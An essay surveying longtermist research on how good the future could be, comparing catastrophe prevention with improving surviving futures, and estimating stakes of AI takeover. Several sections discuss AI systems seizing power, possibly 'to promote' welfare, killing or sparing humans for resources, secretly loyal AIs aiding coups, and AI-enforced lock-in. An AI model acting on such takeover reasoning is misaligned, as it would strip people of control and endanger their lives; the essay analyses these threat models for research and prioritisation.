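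A different objection is that the scale stops at zero. A civilisation that filled the galaxies with miserable digital minds would be worse than nothing, and no product of numbers between 0 and 1 can represent that. Allowing a factor to be negative changes the advice as well as the total. If nine factors are 0.8 and the tenth, the average welfare of digital minds, is −0.8, the future is worth about −0.11. Raising the other nine to 1 would lower it to −0.8, because a larger and more capable civilisation would then create more misery. Two negative factors would multiply to a positive number, so at most one factor can sensibly decide whether the whole is good or bad. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse replied that he and MacAskill had left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, and that they didn't consider them very unlikely.

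### Which moral views make the target narrow?

Whether a common-sense utopia is close to the best possible future depends heavily on how value grows with resources. If value is proportional to resources, a perfect society that fills the Milky Way and leaves the other galaxies empty achieves only about one 20-billionth of the possible value.

Even a civilization that used all the galaxies could miss most of the possible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect a few uses of matter and energy to be far better than nearly all the others. They quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love, and cite a survey in which more than half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second. This is thin evidence about minds not yet built, and Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect Russell of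 exaggerating. But if the best experiences are even 100 times as valuable as ordinary happy ones for the same resources, a universe of ordinary happiness achieves 1% of the possible value.

An upper limit on the value of the whole universe wouldn't solve this problem. The universe is probably so large that humanity can change its total value only slightly, and any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. In practice, value would therefore still grow almost in proportion to the resources humanity used.

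The limit therefore has to apply to the difference that humanity makes. Suppose that a common-sense utopia around one star gets halfway to the limit, and that bad things have a separate limit of the same size. A civilisation spread over all 10²² star systems would easily reach the upper limit. But if just one of those systems were as bad as the utopia is good, the bad things would be halfway to their own limit. On this view, that one system would reduce the value of the future by half, to at most 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

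The forgiving version subtracts the bad from the good first and applies the limit to what is left. A future can therefore rate highly despite a good deal of misery. Oddly, this also means that if a million galaxies of suffering were exactly offset by happiness elsewhere, so that the future was no better than extinction, adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make it mostly great.

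Moorhouse and MacAskill regard this as a serious defect, but the alternatives have awkward implications too. If value is proportional to resources, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and a 99.999% chance of extinction is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Anyone who finds that choice mad has a reason to keep the forgiving view despite its sudden jump.

If we split our confidence between views of value, whether the common-sense utopia counts as mostly great depends on how we compare the stakes across those views. Moorhouse and MacAskill give equal weight to three views, one with no upper limit on value and two with a limit. If the first values the common-sense utopia at almost nothing and the other two value it at 0.8, the average is about 0.53, just enough to count as mostly great. But this average is right only if the gap between extinction and the best future matters equally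 on all three views. In the 1920s astronomers learned that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than people had thought. With this method, the discovery would have cut the unlimited view's influence on ordinary choices by a factor of a billion, which seems absurd. The methods that Moorhouse and MacAskill find more plausible give that view more influence, so fewer futures count as mostly great.

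Moorhouse added in the discussion thread that even a future with a hundred-thousandth of the possible value might still contain far more joy, freedom and discovery than the world has ever known.

### Would people come to aim at the good?

People might reach a narrow moral target if they aimed at it. Few arrangements of metal can fly, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), also by Moorhouse and MacAskill, asks whether most people with power would work out what makes a future good and then want to bring it about. A surprising number of people who read the drafts thought even a dictator would do so under good conditions.

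Nearly everyone values health, wealth and freedom, but these are useful for almost any purpose, so we can infer little from this agreement about what people would do once they had plenty of all three. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to a walk. Two people who leave the same spot are close together after ten metres whichever way they go, but after 100 miles a small difference in direction puts them far apart.

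Past moral progress is also an uncertain guide to the future. Groups that suffered discrimination won much of that progress by protesting and going on strike. Chickens can't protest or strike, and engineers could design digital minds that never complain.

Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes and faulty reasoning, which cause much of today's moral disagreement. But people might not want advice that would change their goals. Politicians, for example, tend to hire advisers who share their outlook. Similarly, someone may buy their partner a birthday present even if they suspect that, after countless years of ethical reflection, they would spend the money on strangers instead.

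Moorhouse and MacAskill's main argument applies whether or not there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone wants. If there are, they may well seem alien, and people who learned them might not care. If there aren't, nothing leads people with different starting points to exactly the same views. Even two classical utilitarians could disagree about which experiences are best, and each would then regard the other's universe as mostly wasted.

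The second half of this argument holds only if the target is very narrow, since rough agreement would be enough for anyone with forgiving values. Slow persuasion may also be more effective than the first half implies. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine trying to explain online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC. He would hardly have seen the point, but 4,500 years later many people do. In a civilisation with millions of years ahead of it, people's views could change just as gradually, provided nobody locked in the early ones.

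Greater wealth might also make people more generous. Each extra dollar people spend on themselves benefits them less, while money given to others can keep doing good, so even slightly altruistic people might eventually give away most of an enormous fortune. Billionaires' giving today offers little support for this. They own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Some people might also want more galaxies simply to own them, as collectors want more coins.

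### Trade between people who disagree

The future might be very good even if only a minority of people aim for what is morally best. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a small minority are total utilitarians. The majority could keep the Milky Way and leave the other 20 billion galaxies to the minority, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. Deals can also work when two groups want different things from the same resources. People who value bliss and people who value wisdom could agree to create minds that have both.

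Forethought sees this as the most likely route to a mostly-great future, partly because superintelligence could find such deals and enforce them. The first deal works because the majority's wants are limited. When both sides always want more, and want incompatible things, trade may leave each little better off than if it had kept its original share. For example, two groups that want to fill space with temples to different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

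The outcome then depends on how much the people with the right values own at the start. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess, very roughly, that altruists would be ten times as common among people whose wants grow without limit as in the whole population. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 100 is an altruist, so that altruists make up a tenth of the people whose wants grow without limit. If this larger group ends up with the distant galaxies in equal shares, and one altruist in five has the right values, those values would govern 2% of the galaxies. The future would then achieve about 2% of its potential, assuming nobody else's use of the galaxies was worth anything by the same standard.

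Several things could prevent even that. A majority might ban the goods that a minority values most, as most countries now ban recreational drugs. Delaying a deal could raise people's demands, because those who would settle for comfort today may want galaxies once they are rich. Groups could also use threats, which can leave everyone worse off than if they had never bargained.

Concentrated power is a more basic obstacle. Suppose one person in 10,000 would hold the right values after reflection. A bargain among eight billion people would include 800,000 of them, but ten rulers chosen at random would have only about a 0.1% chance of including even one.

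MacAskill once estimated the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. Some of these arguments moved him closer to 10%, and after examining them further he settled on 5–10%. The estimate matters for deciding whether to work on preventing catastrophe or on improving the future if humanity survives.

### Who gives the orders?

A superintelligence aligned in the narrow sense would serve whoever controlled it. If it obeyed an elected government, the majority could get what it wanted and ban what it disliked. If millions of people each had one, they could trade on a huge scale, but some might ask theirs for weapons. If it obeyed one person, how the galaxies were used would depend on what that person wanted and whether they ever reconsidered.

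Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* describes how AI could help a small group seize power. Developers could make AI systems loyal to one leader instead of to institutions, or give them loyalties that nobody else can detect. A few people might also keep the best AI for strategy, cyberwarfare or weapons design to themselves.

One can argue that a single ruler might treat people well. Past tyrants often mistreated people because they needed labour or feared rebellion, and flatterers kept the tyrants ignorant of the results. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would need nobody's labour, would have no rivals to fear and could always ask it for the truth. Making every subject rich would cost almost nothing, and after centuries of complete security the ruler might become kinder.

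No ruler has ever been that secure, so nobody knows whether people would respond this way. Even if they did, generosity to subjects would take only a tiny fraction of the cosmic endowment. The ruler would still have to choose good uses for the rest, and nobody else could bargain for different ones. Moorhouse thinks concentrated power looks bad whether the aim is a truly great future or only a better one than is likely.

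### Would a human takeover be worse than an AI takeover?

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson leans towards thinking that a human takeover would be worse. He starts from the view that AI systems live up to human moral standards better than people do. Evolution favoured selfishness and cruelty when they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. AI companies reward their models for appearing kind and honest, and can monitor a model's behaviour far more closely than a society can monitor its members.

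But the comparison should be between the AIs and people who would seize power, and the average AI or person probably wouldn't. Davidson thinks people know much less about the values of future AIs than about the range of human values. That uncertainty could reverse the result. In the illustration below, moral scores follow a bell curve, and any AI or person who scores below −1 takes over if given the chance.

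| Group | Average score | Spread (standard deviation) | Average among those who take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0 | 1 | −1.5 |
| AIs with fairly predictable values | 1 | 1 | −1.4 |
| AIs with very uncertain values | 1 | 3 | −2.8 |

In the last row AIs are better than humans on average, but the ones that take over are much worse.

Davidson gives a reason not to rely too much on this kind of calculation. A takeover would mainly show that training had failed to make the AI defer to people and respect the law. The AI might still care about human welfare, and might even have seized power to promote it. The humans most likely to seize power, by contrast, are often narcissistic, manipulative or callous, and some are sadistic or vengeful. Davidson also expects that an AI clever enough to take over would avoid disastrous blunders, such as mishandling threats, though a human ruler who listened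 to AI advice could avoid them too.

Much of the disagreement is about training. In a LessWrong forum discussion of Davidson's note, also titled *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, the commenter evhub accepted the argument if alignment turns out to be easy. But he expected developers to rely more and more on rewarding results, which would make alignment harder, AI takeover more likely, and the values of the AI that took over probably worse. Davidson had raised a similar worry. Automated tests reward an AI for finishing on time and using resources efficiently, and an AI that cared mostly about such things might waste much of the future.

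Another commenter pointed out that trained systems often learn the wrong goal. For example, one meant to identify tumours learned to identify rulers instead. He added that an AI takeover is much more likely than a human takeover to end in human extinction, because almost no competent person wants everyone dead. A critic answered that no human has ever had enough power to test this, and that a dictator who no longer needed people might replace most of them with more agreeable AIs. The commenter doubted this, since people want most things beyond physical comfort, such as love or submission, from other people. He argued that as long as some humans survive, a terrible regime might eventually give way to a better one.

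The answer matters for alignment research, but comparing the average human takeover with the average AI takeover may be the wrong approach. One participant noted that extra research changes the outcome only where alignment would otherwise have narrowly failed. An AI that narrowly missed being aligned is more likely than most misaligned AIs to keep some human values, so it is a less alarming alternative to a human dictator, unless Tomasik is right that near misses cause the most suffering.

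## Is it better to prevent catastrophe or to improve the futures that avoid it?

MacAskill expects a future without catastrophe to achieve only 5–10% of what is possible. If he is right, people who care about the very long term can help either by making a catastrophe less likely or by improving the future that follows if none happens. Most of them have worked on preventing catastrophe, but in Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill argues that improving the future deserves about as much priority.

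### The arithmetic of Surviving and Flourishing

In his argument, the expected value of the future is roughly S × F. S, or *Surviving*, is the probability that nothing happens this century to fix the value of the future near zero. F, or *Flourishing*, is the expected value of the future if humanity survives in that sense, on a scale where a best feasible future is worth 1.

Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), by MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell, defines "near zero" as within 0.1 percentage points of zero. A paperclip future therefore counts as a failure to survive even if the AI keeps some people alive. A common-sense utopia that never leaves the solar system also counts as a failure to survive if value is proportional to resources.

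MacAskill illustrates the argument by setting S, the chance of avoiding catastrophe, at 0.8 and F, the value of the futures that avoid it, at 0.1, which are close to his own views. The expected value of the future is then 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, or 8% of the best feasible value. Removing every risk of catastrophe would raise this to 1 × 0.1 = 0.10, a gain of 2% of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 0.8 × 1 = 0.80, a gain of 72%, which is 36 times as large. Raising F from 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as removing all risk of catastrophe.

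In general, preventing all catastrophe gains F(1 − S), and perfecting the futures that avoid it gains S(1 − F). The first four rows below use Forethought's inputs, and the last two use illustrative ones.

| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from removing all catastrophe | Gain from perfecting the rest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 9,801 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.90 | 361 |
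| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

The ratio is above 1 whenever S is larger than F. Someone who accepts MacAskill's 10% for Flourishing would have to think catastrophe more than 90% likely for Surviving to be the larger problem. But someone who thinks takeover is very likely, and that the future would be excellent without it, would conclude from the same formula that Surviving is the larger problem.

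Nobody is going to solve either problem completely, so smaller changes are more relevant. With S at 0.8 and F at 0.1, one percentage point more Flourishing is worth 0.008, and one percentage point more Surviving is worth 0.001. Flourishing's advantage therefore shrinks from a factor of 36 to a factor of 8, which is S divided by F.

The formula also treats a rescued future as an average one, and it may not be. Forethought's example is a world that is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If it is well run, F is 19% and the risk of catastrophe is 2%. If it is badly run, F is 1% and the risk is 38%. On average F is still 10% and the risk is still 20%. But if somebody prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that the world was badly run, and the expected value of the future they saved is only

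0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%.

Preventing the catastrophe is then worth about a fifth of what it seemed. The correlation could also run the other way. If a given amount of computing power can support much more capable minds than people expect, AI will become dangerous sooner, and the same computing power could produce more value once the danger is past. MacAskill and Trammell think the first effect is stronger, though they call this debatable.

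### From the size of a problem to a priority

To estimate how much good one more researcher could do, we have to multiply the scale of a problem by two other factors, tractability and neglectedness. Tractability is the share of the problem that would be solved by adding, say, 1% to the resources devoted to it. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more person or dollar would increase those resources, which is larger when few people are working on the problem.

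MacAskill and Trammell guess that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times as neglected as Surviving. Most people don't want to die, and the American government values preventing one death at about $10 million. On that basis, Americans would pay more than $1 trillion to reduce by a tenth of a percentage point the chance of a catastrophe that would kill them all. They pay far less than this now, but they might pay this much as the danger became clearer. Few people would pay to ensure that distant galaxies are well used.

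That lack of interest also makes Flourishing harder to work on. A single foundation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic or pay for alignment research, but rules about digital minds or the ownership of other star systems need governments to agree, and some people would oppose them out of self-interest. Many of these questions will also come up only after AI has begun to transform the world. By then, AI systems may do the work better, and today's plans may be irrelevant. Forethought guesses that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable, and says that if its case for Flourishing is wrong, this is probably the reason.

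MacAskill and Trammell conclude that the two extra factors roughly cancel out, and they estimate that Flourishing has about 100 times the scale. Their figures therefore imply that an extra dollar does between 10 and 1,000 times as much good when spent on Flourishing, though they claim only that the two are at least "in the same ballpark". MacAskill says tractability is why he isn't confident that Flourishing comes first.

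They do give a general reason to think tractability can't be low enough to reverse the result. Suppose each doubling of resources solves the same share of a problem. If a doubling solves 1%, then solving 10% takes ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources. Problems much harder than that look hopeless from the start, so those that seem workable usually differ in tractability by less than a factor of 100.

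This argument works for problems where more effort reliably helps. It is less convincing where people can't tell which direction is better, as with legal rights for digital minds. If a campaign for such rights is almost as likely to do harm as good, its expected benefit could be a thousandth of what it would be if the campaigners knew they were right. The history of AI safety is a better reason for optimism. Ten years ago MacAskill and Trammell were very sceptical that anyone could do useful work on AI takeover, and now dozens of organisations do.

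### Maxipok made precise

Forethought's arithmetic suggests that Bostrom's Maxipok rule, which looks only at the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, leaves out most of what altruists could gain. In their essay *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi go further and argue that following the rule can make the future worse. They split the effect of an action x into two parts:

ΔEVₓ = (Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b).

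ΔEVₓ is how much action x raises the expected value of the future compared with b, the baseline action of wasting the time or money. Pₓ and P_b are the probabilities of avoiding existential catastrophe after x and after b. Kₓ and K_b are the expected values of the future after each action if no catastrophe happens. The formula sets the value of a catastrophe at zero.

The first part is the action's *existential impact*, the gain from making a catastrophe less likely. The second is its *trajectory impact*, the gain from making the future better if there is no catastrophe. Stated precisely, Maxipok is the claim that in the decisions that matter most for the long term, any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best on existential impact. For example, an action that achieves 90% of the greatest possible overall gain might have to achieve at least 88% of the greatest possible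 existential impact.

MacAskill and Assadi's counterexample is a decision about world government. Advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the power to kill everyone, and there is a 1% risk that one of them will do so this century. A strong world government would remove the risk. It would also permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and increase authoritarian control, which would make the future 5% less valuable at every later time. If a future without the government is worth 1, then P_b = 0.99, K_b = 1, Pₓ = 1 and Kₓ = 0.95, and the effect of forming the government is

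(1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04.

If forming a government would remove a 1% risk of existential catastrophe but permanently reduce the future's value by 5%, the expected value of the future would fall from 0.99 to 0.95, where 1 is the value without a catastrophe or the government. Maxipok, the principle of maximizing the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, still recommends the government, because a 5% loss isn't drastic enough to count as one. With the other figure unchanged, the government would be worth forming only if the risk it removed were above 5% or the permanent loss were below 1%.

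But Bostrom offered Maxipok only as a rule of thumb, which one counterexample doesn't refute. A defender can say that decisions like this one are rare, and that people who try to weigh every effect on the distant future will make worse choices than people who concentrate on preventing catastrophes. Answering that defense requires asking how often the trajectory impact is large.

### Are futures either very good or nearly worthless?

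Improving the futures that avoid catastrophe would rarely add much value if every future were either very good or nearly worthless, a premise MacAskill and Assadi call *Dichotomy*. A graph of how likely each level of value is would have one peak near zero, another at some high value, and very little in between. Nothing people did could move the future outside these two peaks, so the only important thing would be to move probability from the low peak to the high one, which is what reducing existential risk does.

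Bostrom himself wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply in this way. They might do so because decent civilisations all converge on the best way to live, or because value has a low upper limit, but both ideas face the difficulties described in the previous section.

A third defence is that the best use of resources is so much better than the others that only futures devoted to it matter. MacAskill and Assadi call this *extremity of the best*, and they call whatever produces the most value from a given amount of matter and energy "valorium". If happiness is all that matters, valorium might be a computer that produces as much bliss as possible per joule. On this view, any other future would be worth almost nothing compared with one full of valorium.

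The test for extremity of the best compares two groups of uses that future people might make of resources. The first group contains uses at least 90% as efficient as the best, and the second contains uses that do some good but fall well short of the best. The claim is true if the second group is, on average, less than a thousandth as valuable as the first.

The comparison has to be with the ways people are likely to use matter, rather than with all the ways it could be arranged. Nearly all possible arrangements are worthless, but people who want good lives won't arrange their galaxies at random, just as General Motors makes cars even though nearly all possible arrangements of matter aren't cars.

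Some evidence from human experience supports the claim. Dostoevsky wrote that a few seconds of the bliss that came with his epilepsy were worth ten years of life. If he meant it literally, the bliss was far more than a thousand times as good, second for second, as ordinary life, since ten years contain over 300 million seconds. Evidence from perception points the other way. Each doubling of the physical strength of a light or a sound usually adds about the same amount to how strong it seems, and there is some evidence that pleasant feelings follow the same pattern. This is compatible with Dostoevsky's report, because experiences of one type might vary little in how good they are while some types are far better than others. For example, holding newborn twins is probably less than twice as good as holding one baby, but either might be many times better than eating ice cream.

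People's choices between imagined lives suggest the opposite. MacAskill and Assadi ask readers to compare ten years as good as the best experiences of their own lives with three days of the best possible experience, followed by nearly ten years that are neither good nor bad. The first option seems better, or at least not clearly worse. Since three days is about a thousandth of ten years, anyone who prefers the first option is treating the best possible experience as less than about a thousand times as good as the best they have known.

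That result may only show what people can imagine. An animal can lose all its chances of reproducing in a minute but can't gain nearly as much in that time, so evolution made pain more urgent than pleasure and did little to make intense joy easy to feel. Engineers designing minds wouldn't have to keep that imbalance. And if beauty or knowledge matters for its own sake, nobody knows how to check whether the deepest possible appreciation of a beautiful object is a thousand times better than enjoying a sunset. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic, which seems right given how little we can infer from any of this about minds that don't exist yet.

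### Why the two peaks might blur

Suppose that extremity of the best is true. Dichotomy still doesn't follow, because different groups could own different parts of the universe. If one group turns a tenth of the galaxies into valorium and everyone else's use of the rest is a thousandth as good, the future is worth

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.001 ≈ 0.101,

or about 10% of the best. If the group had 40% of the galaxies, the future would be worth about 40%. Any value in between is possible, and people can affect it by changing how much each group has when space settlement begins.

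Dividing resources finely enough might bring back the two peaks, but people could still move the higher one. Suppose a million groups share the galaxies equally, and each has an independent 10% chance of choosing valorium. Almost exactly 10% of the groups will then choose it, so the future will be worth about 10% as much as the best possible future, or nothing if there is a catastrophe. If better education or more open debate raised each group's chance to 11%, the higher peak would move to about 11%. Under Dichotomy, nothing people do can have this effect.

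Uncertainty also makes the peaks less distinct. Someone who gives 50% probability to each of two theories, one with two sharp peaks and one on which the value of futures varies smoothly, should give substantial probability to futures of intermediate value. Uncertainty about whether moral views will converge, or whether value has a limit, has the same effect.

A defender of Dichotomy can answer that the theories shouldn't have equal influence. If the best futures are far more valuable on the theory with two peaks, then more is at stake if that theory is true, so we should act mostly as if it is. But the same reasoning also applies to ratios larger than a thousand. In the illustration below, ordinary uses of resources are worth 1 on every theory, and each more extreme theory is ten times less likely than the one before it.

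| How much better the best use is | Probability of the theory | Contribution to the expected value of the best use |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 90% | 9 |
| 1,000 times | 9% | 90 |
| 100,000 times | 0.9% | 900 |

The least likely theory contributes the most, and a theory with a ratio of 10 million would contribute even more. The expected value grows without limit unless the probabilities fall at least as fast as the ratios rise. MacAskill and Assadi take this as a sign that the method gives too much weight to extreme theories. They are probably right, but nobody has a settled way to compare the stakes between theories, so the argument from uncertainty weakens Dichotomy without disproving it.

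Maxipok might still work as a rule of thumb under a weaker premise, that most things that could permanently damage the future would destroy more than 90% of its value. A permanent dictatorship or a permanent ban on moral debate might do this. They would then count as existential catastrophes, and people following Maxipok would try to prevent them. The world government that reduces the future's value by exactly 5% would be an odd exception. It is hard to say whether such cases really are exceptions, because moderate losses also look common if the value of a future is a product of many factors.

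### Does anything short of catastrophe last?

Even a large improvement doesn't help the distant future if it disappears after a few centuries. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (Hutchinson, 2026) raises this objection to longtermists, people who give great weight to the very long run. Hutchinson thinks it is extremely hard to predict how anything done now will affect the world in trillions of years, because the effects of most actions "wash out". Human extinction looks like the clear exception.

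But if extinction were the only thing with lasting effects, most work on AI takeover would lose its long-term justification. An AI that killed everyone would probably go on to build its own civilisation. To claim that this would be worse than a human civilisation, one has to accept that events this century can predictably change how good a civilisation is for billions of years, which contradicts the objection. People who work on alignment for the sake of the distant future therefore can't use the objection to dismiss work on Flourishing.

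Extinction by itself may also change less than it seems to. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill estimates a more than 50% chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation on Earth if humans died out and most other mammals survived. He also estimates about a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe if nobody from Earth did. If both chances are 50% and independent, the region has a 25% chance of staying empty. Preventing human extinction would then be worth about 75% less than if the region were certain to stay empty, assuming the replacements were as good as people.

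In reply to Hutchinson, MacAskill estimated a less than 1% chance that an event by 2100 will prevent life from Earth from ever spreading to the stars, and a more than 50% chance that one will meaningfully change the long-term value of Earth-originating civilisation. He accepted that the second figure would be lower if it counted only effects that anyone could predict, but not by enough to change his mind.

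His confidence comes from the idea of lock-in, in which society settles into a lasting state. Constant change in the past doesn't rule this out, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably before it settles in a slot. Change has come when rulers died, their heirs disagreed with them, or new technology helped their enemies. Advanced AI could remove each of these sources.

MacAskill summarises one way a single dominant power could make its constitution last, from *AGI and Lock-in* by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. The power would train an AI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, then put the AI in charge of the police and the army. It would keep copies of the AI in many places so that no accident could destroy them all. Whenever it suspected that the AI's goals had drifted, it would reload the original to check the current version. MacAskill compares this to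 calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. Two rival powers could use the same method to make a treaty permanent, if each could verify the goals of the other's AIs.

Individual rulers could last too. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo and the secret police with copies of himself. A government might not need secret police if it could design its citizens to be loyal. It also wouldn't need all these tools at the start. If a regime can secure itself for ten years, it can use that time to find a way to last twenty more, and use those twenty to find a way to last another forty. MacAskill calls this *lock-in escape velocity* and thinks it may already be achievable.

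Settling space could have a similar effect without a dictator. Attacking another star system might be very hard, because of the distances and because the defenders could surround themselves with dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attackers wanted. Whoever first settled each system could then keep it for as long as they liked. Hutchinson wonders whether faster ships would overtake the first ones, and they easily could. If one group launched a probe at 99% of the speed of light, and a century later another group launched one at 99.9%, the second would pass the first after about 11,000 light years, less than the width of the Milky Way. A head start therefore secures few distant galaxies unless the leaders also have nearly the best possible ships or can stop anyone else from launching.

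The case for lock-in has other gaps. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky called his own main discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy", although his argument that this may be the most important century partly relies on it. An AI that enforced a constitution would also keep learning, and might come to understand words such as "person" or "harm" differently. Reloading the original AI would correct that, but it would then have to judge situations its makers had never imagined. Hutchinson notes that technological breakthroughs have often upset the balance of power, and AI could bring many at once.

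A project can still be worthwhile if its effects probably won't last. Suppose a reform would raise Flourishing from 0.10 to 0.11 if it lasted, but has only a 10% chance of lasting. If Surviving is 0.8, the reform's expected gain is 0.8 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0008, the same as cutting the risk of catastrophe by 0.8 percentage points. With a 1% chance of lasting, it would match a cut of 0.08 percentage points, which is still a lot for one reform. The harder part is finding a reform that anyone can be confident would raise Flourishing by that much.

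### The best case for putting catastrophe first

That difficulty is the strongest reason to keep working mainly on catastrophe. People can make a pandemic less likely without knowing what the best future looks like, but to improve the values of a galactic civilisation they need at least a rough idea, and they could easily be wrong. MacAskill thinks people should assume they have almost no idea, so he recommends aiming for a society that could find its own way to a near-best future. But that target is vaguer than zero pandemics, and progress towards it is harder to judge.

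Solving alignment might also greatly improve the futures that avoid catastrophe. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes an "all or nothing" view, on which people either fail to align AI and lose control for good, or succeed and have it solve their other problems. If so, S and F aren't separate targets. Suppose alignment prevents catastrophe in the 20% of futures that would have ended in it, and those futures are then worth 0.5 instead of the average 0.1. Preventing catastrophe then gains 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, five times MacAskill's 2%. If they are worth only 1.9%, as in Forethought's example of a badly run world, the gain is about 0.004. The two guesses differ by a factor of 26, so the disagreement matters nearly as much as the original ratio of 36.

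MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that superintelligence will arrive too late for some problems. People may have to prevent an AI-assisted coup before there is any aligned superintelligence to advise them. Countries might agree to share power while none of them knows who will win, but the winner would have little reason to agree afterwards. These examples are convincing, and they also show that the all-or-nothing view depends on building AI that pursues what people would want on reflection. Such an AI might refuse to help with a coup, whereas one that obeys its owner makes the owner's coup easier. Research on how to build the first kind would raise both Surviving and Flourishing.

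Preventing catastrophe is also easier to agree on. The United States and China could both accept a treaty against engineered plagues without agreeing about religion, democracy or who should own resources in space. If either proposed to settle the values of future civilisations, the other would see it as an attempt to take over. Forethought treats the popularity of survival as a reason for altruists to work on something more neglected. But popular causes can succeed quickly, and if superintelligence is only a few years away, a new field may not have time to produce anything. MacAskill and Trammell say that work on the most neglected parts of Flourishing looks better if AGI is at least three years off.

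Many projects both help prevent catastrophe and improve the futures that avoid it. Hutchinson mentions pausing AI development, which would give people more time to prepare for every kind of risk, and protecting whistleblowers at AI companies. Where the two aims conflict, people can sometimes change the project. MacAskill and Assadi suggest adding clauses to major treaties so that the treaties lapse unless governments renew them. Suppose such a clause left only a 10% chance that the world government in their example became permanent, and that the danger from bioweapons had passed by the time the treaty lapsed. If the temporary restrictions did almost no harm on a cosmic scale, the expected loss would fall from 5% to 0.5%, and the future would be worth 0.995 with the government and 0.99 without it.

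## What are the stakes for people alive today?

Most people care more about whether they and their families will live than about who ends up with distant galaxies. For them, the worst thing about a misaligned takeover is that it might kill them, while the best thing about an aligned superintelligence might be that it cures ageing before they die of it.

### How many people would a takeover kill?

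*But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) gives several reasons why an AI that was indifferent to people, rather than hostile, would kill them. It could burn plants and animals for energy. If it surrounded the sun with solar collectors, Earth would freeze. And people who have built one superintelligence could build another, so killing them might be easier than guarding against them forever. Similarly, the number of horses fell sharply after the car arrived, and those that remain are there because some people like horses.

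Much depends on whether the AI would care about people at all. Soares thinks making it care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. Christiano replied that a tiny bit would probably be enough for it to spare people, because killing everyone would gain it only a billionth to a trillionth of its eventual resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people would spend more than that on protecting the environment or even on treating fictional characters well.

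Ryan Greenblatt reached a similar figure in 2025 in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He thinks sparing people would mainly delay the AI. An AI that built factories as fast as it could might boil the oceans, but keeping people alive through this, perhaps in shelters, would probably slow it down by less than a month. On Ord's figures, a year's delay loses one part in five billion of the reachable galaxies, so a month's delay would lose about one part in 60 billion. This is well under the billionth that Greenblatt allows. He thinks even preserving Earth's environment would probably lose less than a billionth.

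He puts the chance that the AI has at least a slight reason to spare people at about 85%. It might have picked up some concern for them in training, or aliens might offer it something in return for keeping people alive. But a slight reason might not be enough if the AI was impatient, was racing against other AIs, or neglected such a small task. He puts the chance of such a failure at 20%, which leaves 0.85 × 0.8, or roughly 70%, that people survive the building boom because of a slight motive. He then adjusts for the chance that the AI cares about people much more than slightly, and adds two other ways people could die.

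| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people die in expectation |
| The AI wants to kill people or alter them drastically | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The struggle for control | 5% | About 25% of people die in expectation, if expansion doesn't kill everyone |

Greenblatt estimates a 25% chance of extinction after a takeover. If humanity survives, he expects about 35% of people to die, so the expected death toll from a takeover is about half of everyone alive (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35). He calls the subject very speculative, and he counts as death some fates that others might not, such as an AI rewiring people's brains to make them approve of it.

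Some readers expected far more deaths. One gave only a 10–15% chance that the AI would care even slightly about people, because training good enough to produce real concern for them would probably have prevented the takeover. Replacing Greenblatt's 85% with 12.5%, the midpoint of that range, lowers the chance that slight concern saves people from about 70% to about 10%. Another reader thought people would resist while the oceans boiled, so the AI would either lose early or have to wipe them out, and expected about 89% of people to die if a takeover succeeded.

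The argument that an AI would spare humans because doing so takes few of its resources is most convincing once the AI is securely in charge, and much weaker during a fight. Christiano himself thought the most likely cause of extinction was conflict between powerful AIs, because a few days' head start might decide which of them wins even though it would make almost no difference to their combined resources.

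### Survival without power

A billionth of the reachable galaxies is still 20 galaxies. They would contain about 10¹³ star systems, or more than 1,000 for each person now alive. Someone who cares only about existing people might therefore be content with a future in which AIs took almost everything.

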